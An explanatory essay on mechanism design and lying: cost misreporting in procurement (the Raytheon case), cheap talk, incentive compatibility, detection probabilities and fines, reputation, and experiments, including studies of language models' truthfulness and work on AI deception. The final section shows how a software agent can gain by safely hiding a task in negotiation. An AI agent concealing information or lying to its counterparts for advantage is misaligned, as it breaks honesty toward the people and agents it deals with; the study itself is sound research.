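# Discoverable and concealable lies, and how an environment can be designed to make truth-telling stable

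## Why self-interested agents lie, and what it means for truth-telling to be stable

Many agreements depend on information that only one side holds. A contractor knows what a job will cost, and the buyer mostly does not. The same goes for taxpayers and their incomes, factory owners and their emissions, and software agents that negotiate over tasks only they can see. The side with the information may gain by misreporting it. Whether it does so depends partly on the environment: whether anyone can check the statement, how likely a lie is to be exposed, and what happens to the speaker if it is. A lie is discoverable if it has some chance of exposure in the environment where it is told, and safe if it has none. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for self-interested people with private information, provides exact conditions under which they will tell the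 truth. Computer scientists use the same conditions for artificial agents.

### A contractor and a buyer

From 2012 to 2013, and again from 2017 to 2018, employees of the arms manufacturer Raytheon gave the U.S. Department of Defense false information while negotiating two contracts, one for Patriot missile systems and one for operating a radar. The company later admitted it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Raytheon Company to Pay Over $950M in Connection with Defective Pricing*, the schemes led the Department of Defense to overpay by more than $111 million.

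A simplified case shows why a firm might lie about its costs. A buyer needs ten radar units that only one firm makes. Each unit costs the firm either $6 million or $10 million, and only the firm knows which. The buyer asks for the unit cost and pays the figure the firm names plus $1 million for each unit. If the cost is $6 million and the firm says so, it collects $70 million, spends $60 million and earns $10 million. If it claims $10 million instead, it collects $110 million and earns $50 million. A firm whose cost really is $10 million earns $10 million by saying so and would lose $30 million by claiming $6 million.

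Game theorists call the firm's private information its *type*, which here is its true unit cost, and call what it tells the buyer its *report*. A lie is a report that differs from what the firm knows to be true. The *mechanism* is the set of rules that turns reports into outcomes, payments and checks. In this case, the buyer orders ten units at the reported cost plus a margin. An *equilibrium* is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody could do better by changing their own conduct if everyone else's stays the same. The only equilibrium under these rules is for the firm to report $10 million whatever its cost, so the buyer learns nothing about the cost from the report. Truth-telling is stable when it is an equilibrium, because then no agent can gain by lying.

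### What talk alone can convey

Often there is no fixed payment rule, and the listener hears a message and then does what suits it best. Economists call this *cheap talk* when messages are free to send and nobody checks them. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows with an example that such talk can still carry information. A company, Rayco, wants to give Sally either a demanding job or an easy one, depending on her ability, which only she knows. If an able Sally would be bored in the easy job and a less able Sally would be miserable in the demanding one, she has no reason to lie, so Rayco can simply ask her.

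If the demanding job instead pays so well that Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and Rayco learns nothing from the claim. If Rayco thinks high and low ability are equally likely, then under Farrell and Rabin's payoffs it expects 1.5 from giving her the undemanding job and 0.5 from giving her the demanding one, so it gives her the undemanding job. This hurts Sally when her ability is high, because she would have told the truth but had no way to make her claim credible. Sobel's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2007) give the general condition that talk can convey information only if different types want different responses from the listener.

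*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the case where the speaker's and listener's interests partly agree. In the standard version, the truth is a number *t*, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener wants the action to equal *t*, the speaker wants it to equal *t* + *b*, and each loses the square of the distance between the action and their ideal. A department head who wants a budget somewhat larger than the work needs is in roughly the speaker's position.

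Exact statements cannot be credible here. If the listener took the number at face value, the speaker would add *b*, and if the listener subtracted *b*, the speaker would add more. A vague statement can be credible because any exaggeration would then be too large to benefit the speaker. Suppose *b* = 0.12. In the most informative equilibrium, the speaker says only whether *t* is below or above 0.26, and the listener responds with the midpoint of the interval, 0.13 or 0.63. A speaker with *t* = 0.2 would like an action of 0.32. The honest message leads to 0.13, which is 0.19 too low, while the lie leads to 0.63, which is 0.31 too high.

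In general each interval is longer than the one before it by 4*b*, and *N* intervals fit only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) < 1. A bias of 0.01 allows seven intervals, 0.04 four, 0.08 three and 0.12 two. At 0.25 or above, talk conveys nothing. A "babbling" equilibrium also always exists, in which the listener ignores every message, so the speaker has no reason to make them informative.

Real speakers often reveal more than the theory predicts. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight large language models the speaker's role and told them the true number, the bias and the payoff rule. The models typically answered with the true number plus the bias. On a scale from 0 (the message reveals nothing) to 1 (it reveals everything), they averaged between 0.82 and 0.96 across the four positive biases, excluding one model with too many malformed answers. The most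 informative equilibrium would give 0.18 to 0.53. The exaggeration gained the models nothing, since a listener who knows the bias can subtract it. Human subjects also frequently reveal more than the equilibrium predicts. The theory assumes agents who lie whenever lying benefits them, and it predicts rather poorly how people or language models talk. But someone who writes rules for strangers has to account for agents who do behave that way.

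### Incentive compatibility and the revelation principle

Write *u*(*r*, *t*) for the payoff that an agent of type *t* expects from reporting *r* when all the others report truthfully. A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if, for every type *t* and every report *r*,

*u*(*t*, *t*) ≥ *u*(*r*, *t*).

Truth-telling is stable when no type gains by pretending to be another. The radar contract does not meet this condition, because a firm with a cost of $6 million earns 50 by lying and 10 by telling the truth.

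The buyer can repair the contract without checking anything. Suppose that the firm will accept any price that covers its cost, and that the buyer offers $80 million for ten units to a firm that reports the low cost and $50 million for five units to a firm that reports the high one. The profits, in millions of dollars, are then:

| True unit cost | Reports 6 | Reports 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 80 − 60 = 20 | 50 − 30 = 20 |
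| 10 | 80 − 100 = −20 | 50 − 50 = 0 |

Neither type gains by lying, and paying one dollar more for the low report would make the low-cost firm strictly prefer the truth. To get honest reports, the buyer gives the low-cost firm $20 million of profit and, when costs are high, buys five fewer units than it would if it knew the firm's costs. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, recounts that David Baron and Roger Myerson found the same trade-off in 1982 for a regulator who cannot see a monopolist's costs.

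By the *revelation principle*, any outcome a mechanism achieves in equilibrium can also be achieved by one that just asks agents for their types and makes honest reporting an equilibrium. Extra rounds of bargaining or more elaborate messages therefore offer no advantage. In an equilibrium of the original mechanism, each type *t* sends some message *m*(*t*). A second mechanism can ask each agent for its type and produce the outcome that *m*(*t*) would have produced. If an agent of type *t* gained by claiming to be *t*′ in the new mechanism, it would also have gained by sending *m*(*t*′) in the old one, so the old one would not have been in equilibrium. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium of the new mechanism, with the same outcomes. The argument assumes that every type can send every report, and it can fail where some false reports are impossible.

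The revelation principle guarantees that an honest version of a mechanism exists, but that version keeps the original's losses. Under the honest equivalent of the original radar contract, the firm reports its cost and receives $110 million regardless. The loss is clearer in two-sided bargaining, where a seller and a buyer each name a price and trade at a price in between if the bid exceeds the asking price. If their values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, then in one equilibrium a seller who values the object at 0.5 asks 0.58 and a buyer who values it at 0.7 bids 0.55. They fail to trade, though both could have gained. An honest version of this equilibrium must rule out the same trades, and Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism with voluntary participation can achieve every mutually beneficial trade. Incentive compatibility also doesn't guarantee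 that honesty is the only equilibrium. This bargaining game has infinitely many other equilibria, and in the worst of them all the gains from trade are lost.

### Honesty without a check, and honesty that needs one

In some settings the rules alone make the truth the best report. The standard example is the second-price auction, in which bidders submit sealed bids and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If an object is worth $70 to a bidder, raising the bid to $80 changes the result only when the best rival bid is between $70 and $80. The bidder then wins but overpays, by $5 if the rival bid is $75. Lowering the bid to $60 changes the result only when the best rival bid is between $60 and $70. The bidder then loses the auction and misses a gain, which would have been $5 if the rival bid is $65. A bid of $70 is therefore best whatever the others do, and nobody needs to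 find out what the object was worth to the winner. The same rule works in reverse for a buyer choosing among contractors. The lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid, so a contractor can do no better than to bid its true cost.

Truthful bidding is the best strategy in a second-price auction, but agents have to see this for the design to work. People in laboratory experiments tend to overbid. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) found that four older language models underbid, with average shortfalls between $0.50 and $5.30 on values drawn from a range of $0 to $49. The average shortfall shrank to between $0.10 and $1.20 when a rising price replaced the sealed bid, so that a bidder only had to decide at each step whether to stay in. The two formats reward honesty equally. More capable models were already bidding close to truthfully.

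Auctions need rival bidders, and contracts like the radar menu need types that want different things. Where all types value each outcome the same, *u*(*r*, *t*) depends only on the report. Incentive compatibility then requires that claiming high ability and claiming low ability bring the same payoff, so the rules cannot reward either claim. A check removes this constraint by making the outcome depend on the truth as well as the report. If auditors can inspect the radar firm's books afterwards and the buyer can recover the overcharge plus a large enough penalty, a false report may earn less than a true one.

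American procurement law makes a similar distinction. The U.S. Department of Justice explains that Congress passed the Truth in Negotiations Act in 1962 for sole-source contracts, where there is no price competition, so that government negotiators could see the cost data behind an offer. Contractors need not submit certified cost data when the price rests on "adequate price competition", according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. The duty also depends on the contract's size. For contracts entered into after 30 June 2026, it applies only above $10 million, up from $2.5 million, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026).

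Raytheon was subject to this law and broke it anyway. Some of its false figures were for labour and material costs, which leave records, and the civil settlement resolved a whistleblower suit by a former employee. The lie was discoverable, but that was not enough to prevent it. By contrast, a firm that lies about the lowest price it would have accepted will probably not be caught if nobody wrote that price down.

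### Lies, falsehoods and deception

An audit compares a statement with the facts but cannot by itself show what the speaker believed, so different kinds of untruth need separate names. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) starts from messages with an accepted meaning, such as "the cost is in this range". A message is a lie if the truth, as the speaker knows it, is outside that range, regardless of how the audience reacts. A falsehood is a statement that does not match the facts, whatever the speaker believed. An estimator who copies an outdated steel price in good faith produces a falsehood without lying.

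In Sobel's account, a message is deceptive if the speaker could have sent another that would have left the listener's beliefs closer to the truth. Suppose the radar firm's cost is low. After one message, the buyer would think a low cost 80 percent likely, and after a second, only 40 percent. Sending the second is deceptive, even if every word of it is accurate. The definition doesn't depend on the speaker's motive, so it also covers a doctor who softens a diagnosis for the patient's sake. Sobel calls deception for the speaker's own benefit a bluff, and this is the kind that incentives can encourage or discourage.

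An agent can therefore lie without deceiving anyone, or deceive without lying. A seller who inflates claims that everyone corrects for is lying but deceives no one, much like the language models that added a known bias to the number. A firm that truthfully quotes a supplier's list price but doesn't mention the discount it gets is deceiving without lying.

Sobel remarks that anyone who wants to enforce a law against lying would prefer an objective standard to one that depends on the speaker's beliefs. A standard based on beliefs is even harder to apply to AI systems, since it is often unclear what it would mean for a system to believe something. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) therefore propose in *Truthful AI* that such systems avoid *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where it should have been feasible for an AI system to recognise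 this. An evaluator can apply that test to the statement and the information available, without determining what the system believed or intended.

A further reason concerns incentives. If a rule only forbids a system to contradict its own beliefs, training that rewards a false statement also rewards believing it, and a system that believes the falsehood complies with the rule. Developers could also escape the rule by building systems too opaque for anyone to identify their beliefs. The proposal does not cover silence or statements that are accurate but misleading. Evans and colleagues accept this as a first step because standards for broader truthfulness would be too vague to enforce. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* formally defines the harder concept of deception for learning agents in games, and gives criteria for recognising it from a graph of the game's causal structure.

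Evans and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI systems that talk to people. Agents that bargain with one another on behalf of different owners raise the same problem as the contractor. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines cooperative AI as research that helps individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare, and lists four capabilities this requires: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions. It treats the incentive to deceive, and the risk of being deceived, as the fundamental obstacle to communication where interests partly conflict, and proposes incentive-compatible mechanisms as one remedy. It also notes that problems of information and commitment are often intertwined. For example, a contractor has reason to fear an audit only if it believes the buyer will still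 bother to carry one out after the contract is signed and the money spent.

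## How likely discovery must be, and how large the penalty, to deter a lie

### A detection probability for each lie

An audit is more likely to expose some of a contractor's lies than others. The detection probability, *d*(*r*, *t*), is the chance that a lie is discovered when an agent of type *t* reports *r*. It is above zero for a discoverable lie and zero for a safe one. A firm that claims a unit cost of $10 million is unlikely to be caught if its true cost is $9.9 million, but much more likely to be caught if its true cost is $6 million and its invoices show it.

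Ferraioli and Ventre (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms*, give the example of a planner who asks people where they are before choosing a site for a facility. People want the site nearby, so they may misreport. The planner can check each report against an imperfect GPS logger. Suppose its readings are off by up to 50 metres in either direction, with every error equally likely, and the planner challenges any report more than 50 metres from the reading. An honest report is then never challenged, while someone who misstates their position by 30 metres has a 30 percent chance of exposure. The chance rises to 60 percent for a misstatement of 60 metres, and a misstatement of 100 metres is certain to be exposed.

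The chance of catching a lie also depends on which test the checker chooses. Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, consider sellers who offer discounts to students or veterans. How easily an outsider can pass as a student depends on which questions the seller asks and which documents it demands. Many tests also catch lies in only one direction, because people can fail on purpose. An audition exposes pianists who overstate their ability, but a good pianist can pretend to be poor by playing badly.

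Two lies with the same detection probability can have quite different consequences, depending on who finds out, when, and whether they can prove it to anyone else. Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues, in *Mechanism Design*, describe a committee member who votes against the views he set out in a private e-mail. No auditor threatens him, but the e-mail may leak and damage his reputation. In their model, the payer detects a lie after assigning the work but before paying for it, and so can withhold the money. Ferraioli and Ventre assume that the check comes after the outcome has taken effect, which leaves only a fine. A buyer who merely suspects a supplier of lying can take its business elsewhere, but a court needs evidence before it imposes a fine. Some checks also flag honest agents, which changes the calculation considerably.

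### The deterrence condition

Suppose that a lie gains an agent *G*, compared with telling the truth, if nobody discovers it. If it comes to light, the agent loses the gain and pays a fine *F*. The lie is then worth (1 − *d*)*G* − *dF* on average, and it does not pay when

*d* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *F*).

If a caught liar loses a gain of 10 and pays a fine of 40, the detection probability must be at least 0.2 to deter the lie. At 0.15 the liar still gains 2.5 on average, and at 0.25 the liar loses 2.5. If a caught liar keeps the gain and only pays the fine, the threshold rises to *G*/*F*, or 0.25. If there is no fine and exposure only cancels the gain, lying is profitable on average unless discovery is certain.

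The condition has to hold for every lie an agent might tell, and both the gain and the detection probability change with the size of the lie. Caragiannis and colleagues give an example in which a machine reports how long a job will take, and an inspector can look in only once to see whether it is still running. The inspector aims for the reported finishing time but may arrive somewhat early or late. Suppose the job really takes 10 hours, the inspector arrives at a random moment within four hours of the reported finish, and the machine's owner earns one unit per reported hour. An owner who reports 11 hours is exposed only if the inspector comes between the tenth hour and the eleventh, which has a probability of one in eight. With a fine of 6 the results are:

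| Hours added | Chance of exposure | Chance needed to deter | Average gain from lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 14.3% | 0.125 |
| 3 | 37.5% | 33.3% | −0.375 |
| 8 | 50% | 57.1% | 1 |

Small lies are worth telling because the inspector rarely catches them. Very large ones are worth telling because the chance of exposure stops rising once it reaches one half. At that point, an inspector who arrives early always finds the machine idle, and one who arrives late learns nothing. A fine of 8 would deter every lie of up to eight hours.

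Now suppose that the check also flags a share *a* of honest agents, who pay the same fine. Honesty then costs *aF* on average, and lying has to be worse than that. The condition becomes

*d* ≥ (*G* + *aF*) / (*G* + *F*).

With a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, the threshold in the example rises from 0.2 to 0.28. False alarms weaken deterrence because an agent who may be fined even for telling the truth has less to lose by lying.

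For this reason a stricter check can deter less. In the GPS logger example, a 30-metre lie gains 10 and the fine is 40. If the planner challenges reports more than 50 metres from the reading, the lie has a 30 percent chance of exposure and honest people are not fined, so honesty is the better choice. If the planner cuts the tolerance to 30 metres, the chance of exposing the lie rises to 50 percent, but the check also flags 40 percent of honest reports, which raises the chance of exposure needed to deter the lie to 52 percent. Lying is then the better choice, because a liar loses 15 on average and an honest person loses 16.

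### Whether a large enough penalty can replace detection

The deterrence condition suggests a cheap way to get honest reports. Since a higher fine lowers the detection probability that is needed, a designer could check almost nobody and make the fine enormous. The argument has five premises:

1. Agents lie only if lying raises their average payoff.
2. No lie gains more than some fixed amount *G*.
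3. Every lie has at least some fixed chance *d* of exposure, and *d* is above zero.
4. Nobody who reports honestly pays a fine.
5. The designer can impose a fine of any size, and agents expect it to do so.

A fine of *G*(1 − *d*)/*d* then deters every lie. If the gain *G* is 10 and the detection probability *d* is 1 percent, the fine is 990. If *d* is 0.1 percent, the fine is 9,990.

Caragiannis and colleagues proved that if the possible payoffs are bounded and every lie has a detection probability above some positive minimum, a designer can get agents to report truthfully under any rule for choosing outcomes. In Ferraioli and Ventre's version, multiplying the fine by a hundred lets the designer check one-hundredth as many agents. If the fine grows in proportion to the number of agents, the expected number of checks stays constant. Their mechanisms are also simple enough that even an agent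 who cannot reason about what others will do can see that honesty is best. But Ferraioli and Ventre doubt that fines this large could be enforced.

In the economics of law enforcement, the same reasoning leads to fines that take everything a person has. In *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals*, Polinsky and Shavell (1991) say this result holds only under certain circumstances. They show that when some people are richer than others, the best fine is generally below the wealth of the richest and may well be below the wealth of most people.

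A person who owns 100 cannot pay a fine of 990. To deter that person from a lie worth 10, the chance of discovery must be at least 10/110, or about 9 percent, so a check that works 1 percent of the time is not enough. The designer can instead offer every agent a bonus of 990 for reporting honestly and withhold it if a lie is discovered. This creates the same incentive as the fine and requires no wealth from the agents. Caragiannis and colleagues' proof uses payments in this way. The drawback is that the designer pays 990 to each honest agent to prevent a lie worth 10.

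Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, worked out what a designer can achieve when the penalty has a ceiling. In their example, students mark their own home exams on a scale from 0 to 1, and the teacher can call some of them in to repeat the exam under supervision. The worst grade the teacher may give is −*K*. The teacher picks a cutoff *c*, gives everyone who reports *c* or less a grade of *c* without checking, and checks a higher report *r* with probability

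(*r* − *c*) / (*r* + *K*).

A liar then expects exactly *c*, which every student can get honestly. If the cutoff is zero, the formula reduces to *G*/(*G* + *F*), where the gain *G* is the whole grade. If the teacher also can only cancel a cheater's grade, so that *K* = 0, the formula gives 1 and the teacher must check every positive report. Raising the cutoff to 0.5 lowers the chance of a check on a report of 0.8 to 37.5 percent, but gives 0.5 to everyone whose work deserved less. Adding a penalty of 1 lowers the chance to about 17 percent.

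Meir and colleagues proved that no other rule improves on this trade-off between checking and overgrading if it never punishes honest students and makes truth-telling each student's best choice whatever the others do. If grades were distributed like scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, a teacher whose only penalty is to cancel a grade could check 20 percent of students and overgrade by less than 5 percent on average.

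As the fine grows without limit, the detection probability needed to deter a lie, (*G* + *aF*)/(*G* + *F*), falls towards the false-alarm rate *a*, not towards zero. Even an unlimited fine therefore deters only lies that the check flags more often than it flags the truth. If the fine deters all lying, only innocent people pay it. With a false-alarm rate of 10 percent and a fine of 400, an honest agent loses 40 on average, and anyone who expects to earn less than that from the arrangement will stay out of it.

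A large fixed penalty can even make honest reports unwise. A student whose usual score is 0.8 might get 0.75 on the supervised exam. If any shortfall brings ruin, the student does better to report 0.6. Meir and colleagues avoid this by making the grade change gradually with the supervised score. In their simplest version, the teacher checks a report *r* with probability *r*, gives unchecked students *r* + 1/4, and gives checked students twice their supervised score minus 3/4. A student with an average score of *t* then expects

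1/4 + 2*tr* − *r*²,

which is highest when *r* = *t*. For a student with *t* = 0.6, the honest report yields 0.61 on average, while 0.4 and 0.8 both yield 0.57. The method tolerates any amount of noise as long as the supervised score is right on average. But it requires checks on half the students if their abilities are spread evenly, and it overgrades the weakest by a quarter of the scale.

An audit cannot show what the speaker believed, so even an accurate one catches honest mistakes as well as lies. Suppose 5 percent of honest agents make an error, gain nothing by it, and face the same chance of exposure as a liar. These mistakes hardly weaken deterrence. With a fine of 40, they raise the detection probability needed to deter lying only from 0.2 to about 0.21. But with a fine of 990 and a detection probability of 1 percent, one honest agent in 2,000 loses 990 over a mistake. A better detector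 would catch more mistakes as well as more lies, but it would also allow a much smaller fine.

A fine deters only if someone is willing to impose it. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015) analyzes cases where the punisher is unsure whether a violation took place. A higher fine may then make the punisher less willing to impose it, which reduces its deterrent effect. The paper uses a laboratory experiment to separate these effects.

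Officials would have to be very reluctant to impose a much higher fine before it deterred less than a smaller one. If checks expose 40 percent of lies and officials impose a fine of 40 in half of those cases, the effective probability of punishment is 0.2, just enough to deter a lie worth 10. A fine of 400 needs an effective probability of only 0.024 to deter the same lie, so it would deter less than the smaller fine only if officials imposed it in fewer than about 6 percent of exposed cases. Officials could plausibly be that reluctant when the fine ruins people and the evidence is poor, but a moderate increase in fines is unlikely to make them so.

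People also seem to want penalties in proportion to the lie. In Utikal's laboratory study of false financial statements, *Punishment Motives for Small and Big Lies*, participants punished larger lies more severely even when the economic harm was the same. Small lies are therefore harder to deter, because they receive lighter penalties and are often less likely to be caught by a check.

**Lies with no chance of discovery.** If *d* is zero, the liar is never fined, so the lie is worth *G* however large the fine is. Software agents that negotiate over tasks can sometimes tell such lies. Caragiannis and colleagues found that the set of rules a designer can make truthful depends on which lies are undetectable, not on the size of the fines for other lies.

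Suppose a manager wants to send an employee on a trip only if the employee values it at $400, because a keener employee, who values it at $1,000, would be more useful in the office. If the manager cannot check either claim, no set of payments makes both answers honest. A keen employee will pretend to be less keen unless staying home pays at least $1,000 more than travelling. But a less keen employee would then claim to be keen, giving up a trip worth only $400 to get the $1,000. Now suppose the manager has a 10 percent chance of catching a less keen employee who claims to be keen. A $5,000 fine for that lie, together with a $1,000 payment for staying home, makes both answers honest. The manager still cannot detect the opposite lie, but the payment alone removes the reason to tell it.

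Agents whom nobody can check cause a similar problem. Ferraioli and Ventre studied a community that should build a bridge only if enough residents value it. They found that, in the worst case, the planner must be able to check nearly all the residents to make honesty obviously best for everyone, and the share who can go unchecked shrinks towards zero as the community grows. Severe fines for the residents the planner can check do not make the others honest.

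### Lost trade as a penalty

Many liars never pay a fine but lose business when their partners find out. Suppose an honest trade is worth *v* to an agent in each period, and a discount factor *δ* between 0 and 1 gives the present value of one unit in the next period. The factor is lower if the agent is impatient or the relationship may end. Being shut out of all future trade costs *δv*/(1 − *δ*). Partners often discover a lie only after the deal is done, so assume the liar keeps the gain. Lying does not pay when

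*d* × *δv* / (1 − *δ*) ≥ *G*.

If an honest trade is worth 5 and the discount factor is 0.9, future trade is worth 45, so a lie that gains 10 is unprofitable when the chance of discovery is at least 22 percent. With a discount factor of 0.6, future trade is worth only 7.5, and even certain discovery does not deter the lie.

The condition can also fail when one lie offers an unusually large gain. In the same example, an agent who could gain 50 by lying once would do so and give up the 45. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. A speaker becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and this can sustain long relationships without a binding contract. But an agent with opposed interests also has reason to give accurate information for a while, and at some point it may gain more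 by using that trust to deceive. A good record is therefore weaker evidence of honesty when the stakes are much higher than before.

Losing one partner matters little to an agent that has many others. If an agent deals with 1,000 partners at random and only the deceived one learns of the lie, the expected loss in the example is 0.045 instead of 45. Lost trade can work as a penalty in a large market only if partners share records and those records stay linked to the liar.

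Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens when they do not. In their model, strangers meet at random in a large online community. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, they earn nothing. Newcomers replace a share *α* of the members each period, so 1 − *α* acts like a discount factor. Everyone can see the full history of every identity.

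If nobody can change identity, members can cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous period. Cheating then never benefits a member, as long as no more than half of the members leave each period. If members can freely take new identities, this rule no longer deters cheating, because a cheater can return as a newcomer with a clean record. The community can respond by treating newcomers badly until they have established themselves, so that members lose something by abandoning an old identity. When a tenth of the members leave each period, treating newcomers this way lowers the average payoff from 1 to about 0.95. The loss falls mainly on newcomers who have done nothing wrong.

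In theory, a harsher rule would let members trust newcomers: if everyone stops cooperating for good after a single case of cheating, nobody cheats. But one mistyped key or one malicious member would then end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large community with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better than the one in which newcomers accept poor treatment until they earn trust.

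They also considered entry fees, which make a new identity expensive, but a fee high enough to deter rich people may keep poor people out. Their preferred solution is an identifier that each person can obtain only once for a given community. An intermediary checks that the applicant has not had one before, then signs the new pseudonym without seeing it, using a cryptographic technique called a blind signature. Members can then judge the pseudonym by its past conduct, while the person behind it stays anonymous.

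The model assumes that the history is accurate, but Friedman and Resnick note that eBay users hesitated to leave negative feedback because they feared receiving it in return. Even when the history is accurate, a lasting identity deters lies only if the people who see that history prefer to deal with honest speakers. *Anonymity, Identity, and Lies*, a survey of research on online speech, argues that in a politically polarized setting, identifying speakers can add to misinformation instead of curbing it.

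### How people respond to fines and audits

Under the deterrence condition, a higher fine can substitute for a higher chance of detection. Laske, Silvia Saccardo and Uri Gneezy varied the two separately in an experiment reported in Laske's *Essays in Behavorial and Experimental Economics*. Online participants learned the result of a ten-sided die roll and sent a message about it to another person, who then guessed the number. If the guess was right, the sender earned $5 and the receiver $15, and if it was wrong, the amounts were reversed. The sender also had a $10 participation fee, so a lie that the receiver believed raised the sender's total from $15 to $25. An exposed liar lost either half or all of the $25. The chance of an audit was 5, 10, 25 or 50 percent, and each sender saw only one combination of fine and audit probability.

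Without audits, 51.7 percent of senders lied. With audits, the shares were:

| Chance of an audit | Liar loses half | Liar loses everything |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31.5% | 24.7% |
| 10% | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| 25% | 34.0% | 22.8% |
| 50% | 34.2% | 23.0% |

Having audits at all reduced lying, and so did the larger fine, but a tenfold increase in the chance of an audit had no measurable effect. Laske also compared two conditions in which a lie was worth $18.75 on average. Lying was less common when the audit chance was 25 percent and the fine took everything (22.8 percent lied) than when the chance was 50 percent and the fine took half (34.2 percent).

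These results fit the deterrence condition badly. Under the smaller fine, an exposed sender ends up with $12.50, only $2.50 less than for telling the truth. With *G* = 10 and *F* = 2.5, the threshold is 80 percent, so a purely self-interested sender would always lie. Under the larger fine the threshold is 40 percent, so the same sender would lie at a 25 percent audit chance but not at 50 percent. But about two-thirds of senders told the truth even when lying had the higher expected payoff, and that share did not change when the audit chance crossed the threshold.

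Laske's explanation is that people find it hard to judge whether a single probability is large or small, while the size of a fine is easy to grasp. Two other versions of the experiment support this. When each sender chose a message for all four audit probabilities, lying under the larger fine fell from 19.8 percent at the lowest probability to 3.1 percent at the highest. Under the smaller fine, it fell from 44.2 percent to 27.4 percent in the results table, although the text gives the second figure as 17.0 percent.

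In the other version, senders faced one fixed audit probability for 20 rounds and learned after each round whether they had been audited. In the first round, the probability again made no difference. Over the remaining rounds, 29.7 percent of messages were lies under the smaller fine when the audit probability was 5 percent, and 19.4 percent when it was 50 percent. Under the larger fine, the rate fell from 16.3 percent to about 12 percent.

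The earlier experiments Laske reviews mostly let participants compare probabilities or gain experience, and in most of them detection probabilities mattered. Results differ on whether fines matter more. In Webley's 1987 experiment with 46 participants, the chance of an audit changed how much income people declared, but the fine did not. Friesen (2012), with 139 participants, found fines more effective than detection probability, and Khadjavi (2015), with 408, found the two equally effective when the average cost was the same.

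Laske concludes that harsher fines are probably the better deterrent for small-scale dishonesty. That may be right for one-off decisions like those in the experiment, but the stakes were low, and only one participant in 20 received a bonus. The results provide little evidence about companies that can calculate the odds or about fines that would ruin someone. The repeated version of the experiment suggests that people who face frequent checks, such as ticket inspections on public transport, learn how likely discovery is and respond to it.

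What people know about the fine may matter too. *The Framing of Information and Effective Enforcement Mechanisms* (2020) reports an experiment in which telling participants only the minimum or maximum fine reduced lying more than telling them the exact distribution of fines, and the minimum worked better than the maximum. Laske found that senders told only that they would lose "some" of their earnings lied about as often as those told the amount, but "some", unlike a stated minimum, does not rule out a trivial fine.

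## Hidden and invented tasks in negotiations between software agents

Whether a lie can be discovered depends partly on the kinds of agreement the parties can reach. *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1989) shows this with a problem about two postmen. Each starts at the post office with a bag of letters and has to put every letter in the right mailbox and then return. Distance walked is the only burden, and a postman can carry any number of letters, so two whose routes overlap can save walking by exchanging letters before they set out. Software agents with overlapping jobs are in the same position, for example when two programs need some of the same database records and pay for each query.

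An agent's utility from a deal is the distance it would have walked to deliver its own letters alone, minus the distance it walks under the deal. It rejects any deal that gives it negative utility. Both agents know the map, but each sees only its own letters. They therefore declare their letters simultaneously and then bargain as if both declarations were true, which gives each an opportunity to lie.

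The agents bargain by making concessions. Each begins with a proposal that suits itself, and at every step the agent with relatively more to lose from a breakdown concedes. They end up with the deal that maximizes the product of their two declared utilities. John Nash proposed this standard solution to bargaining problems in 1950. If several deals tie, the agents choose one at random.

### Fixed divisions and lotteries

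A *pure deal* is a fixed division of the letters between the agents. A *mixed deal* divides the letters into two parts and assigns the parts by lottery. Agent A delivers one part with probability *p* and the other with probability 1 − *p*, and agent B delivers the part A does not. An *all-or-nothing deal* is a mixed deal in which one part contains every letter, so one agent delivers them all and the other delivers none.

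Lotteries let the agents divide the savings from cooperation exactly in half, and that division also gives the highest product. Let *C*<sub>A</sub> and *C*<sub>B</sub> be the distances each would walk alone according to its declaration, and let *C* be the length of a single round that delivers all the declared letters. The saving is *C*<sub>A</sub> + *C*<sub>B</sub> − *C*. For each agent to get half of it under an all-or-nothing deal, A must make the round with probability

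*p* = 1/2 + (*C*<sub>A</sub> − *C*<sub>B</sub>) / (2*C*).

The agent that declares more work is therefore more likely to make the round. On average, an all-or-nothing deal saves as much walking as any other lottery, but the deliveries may take longer because one agent does everything while the other waits.

### A hidden letter

Suppose a circular road 8 units long starts and ends at the post office. B has one letter, for a mailbox on the far side, 4 units away. A has two letters, one for a mailbox 1 unit away in one direction and one for a mailbox 3 units away in the other. Working alone, each agent would walk 8 units, but a single trip around the circle delivers all three letters. If both are honest, they toss a coin to decide who makes the trip. Each then walks 4 units on average and has a utility of 4.

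Suppose A hides the letter for the nearest mailbox, so that its declared work is only 6 units. Under pure deals, A can refuse to go around the circle, since that would take longer than its declared work. B has to go to the far side anyway, so it delivers A's declared letter on the same trip. A walks 2 units to deliver the hidden letter and has a utility of 6 instead of 4. The lie is safe because nothing in the negotiation can reveal a letter that A never mentions.

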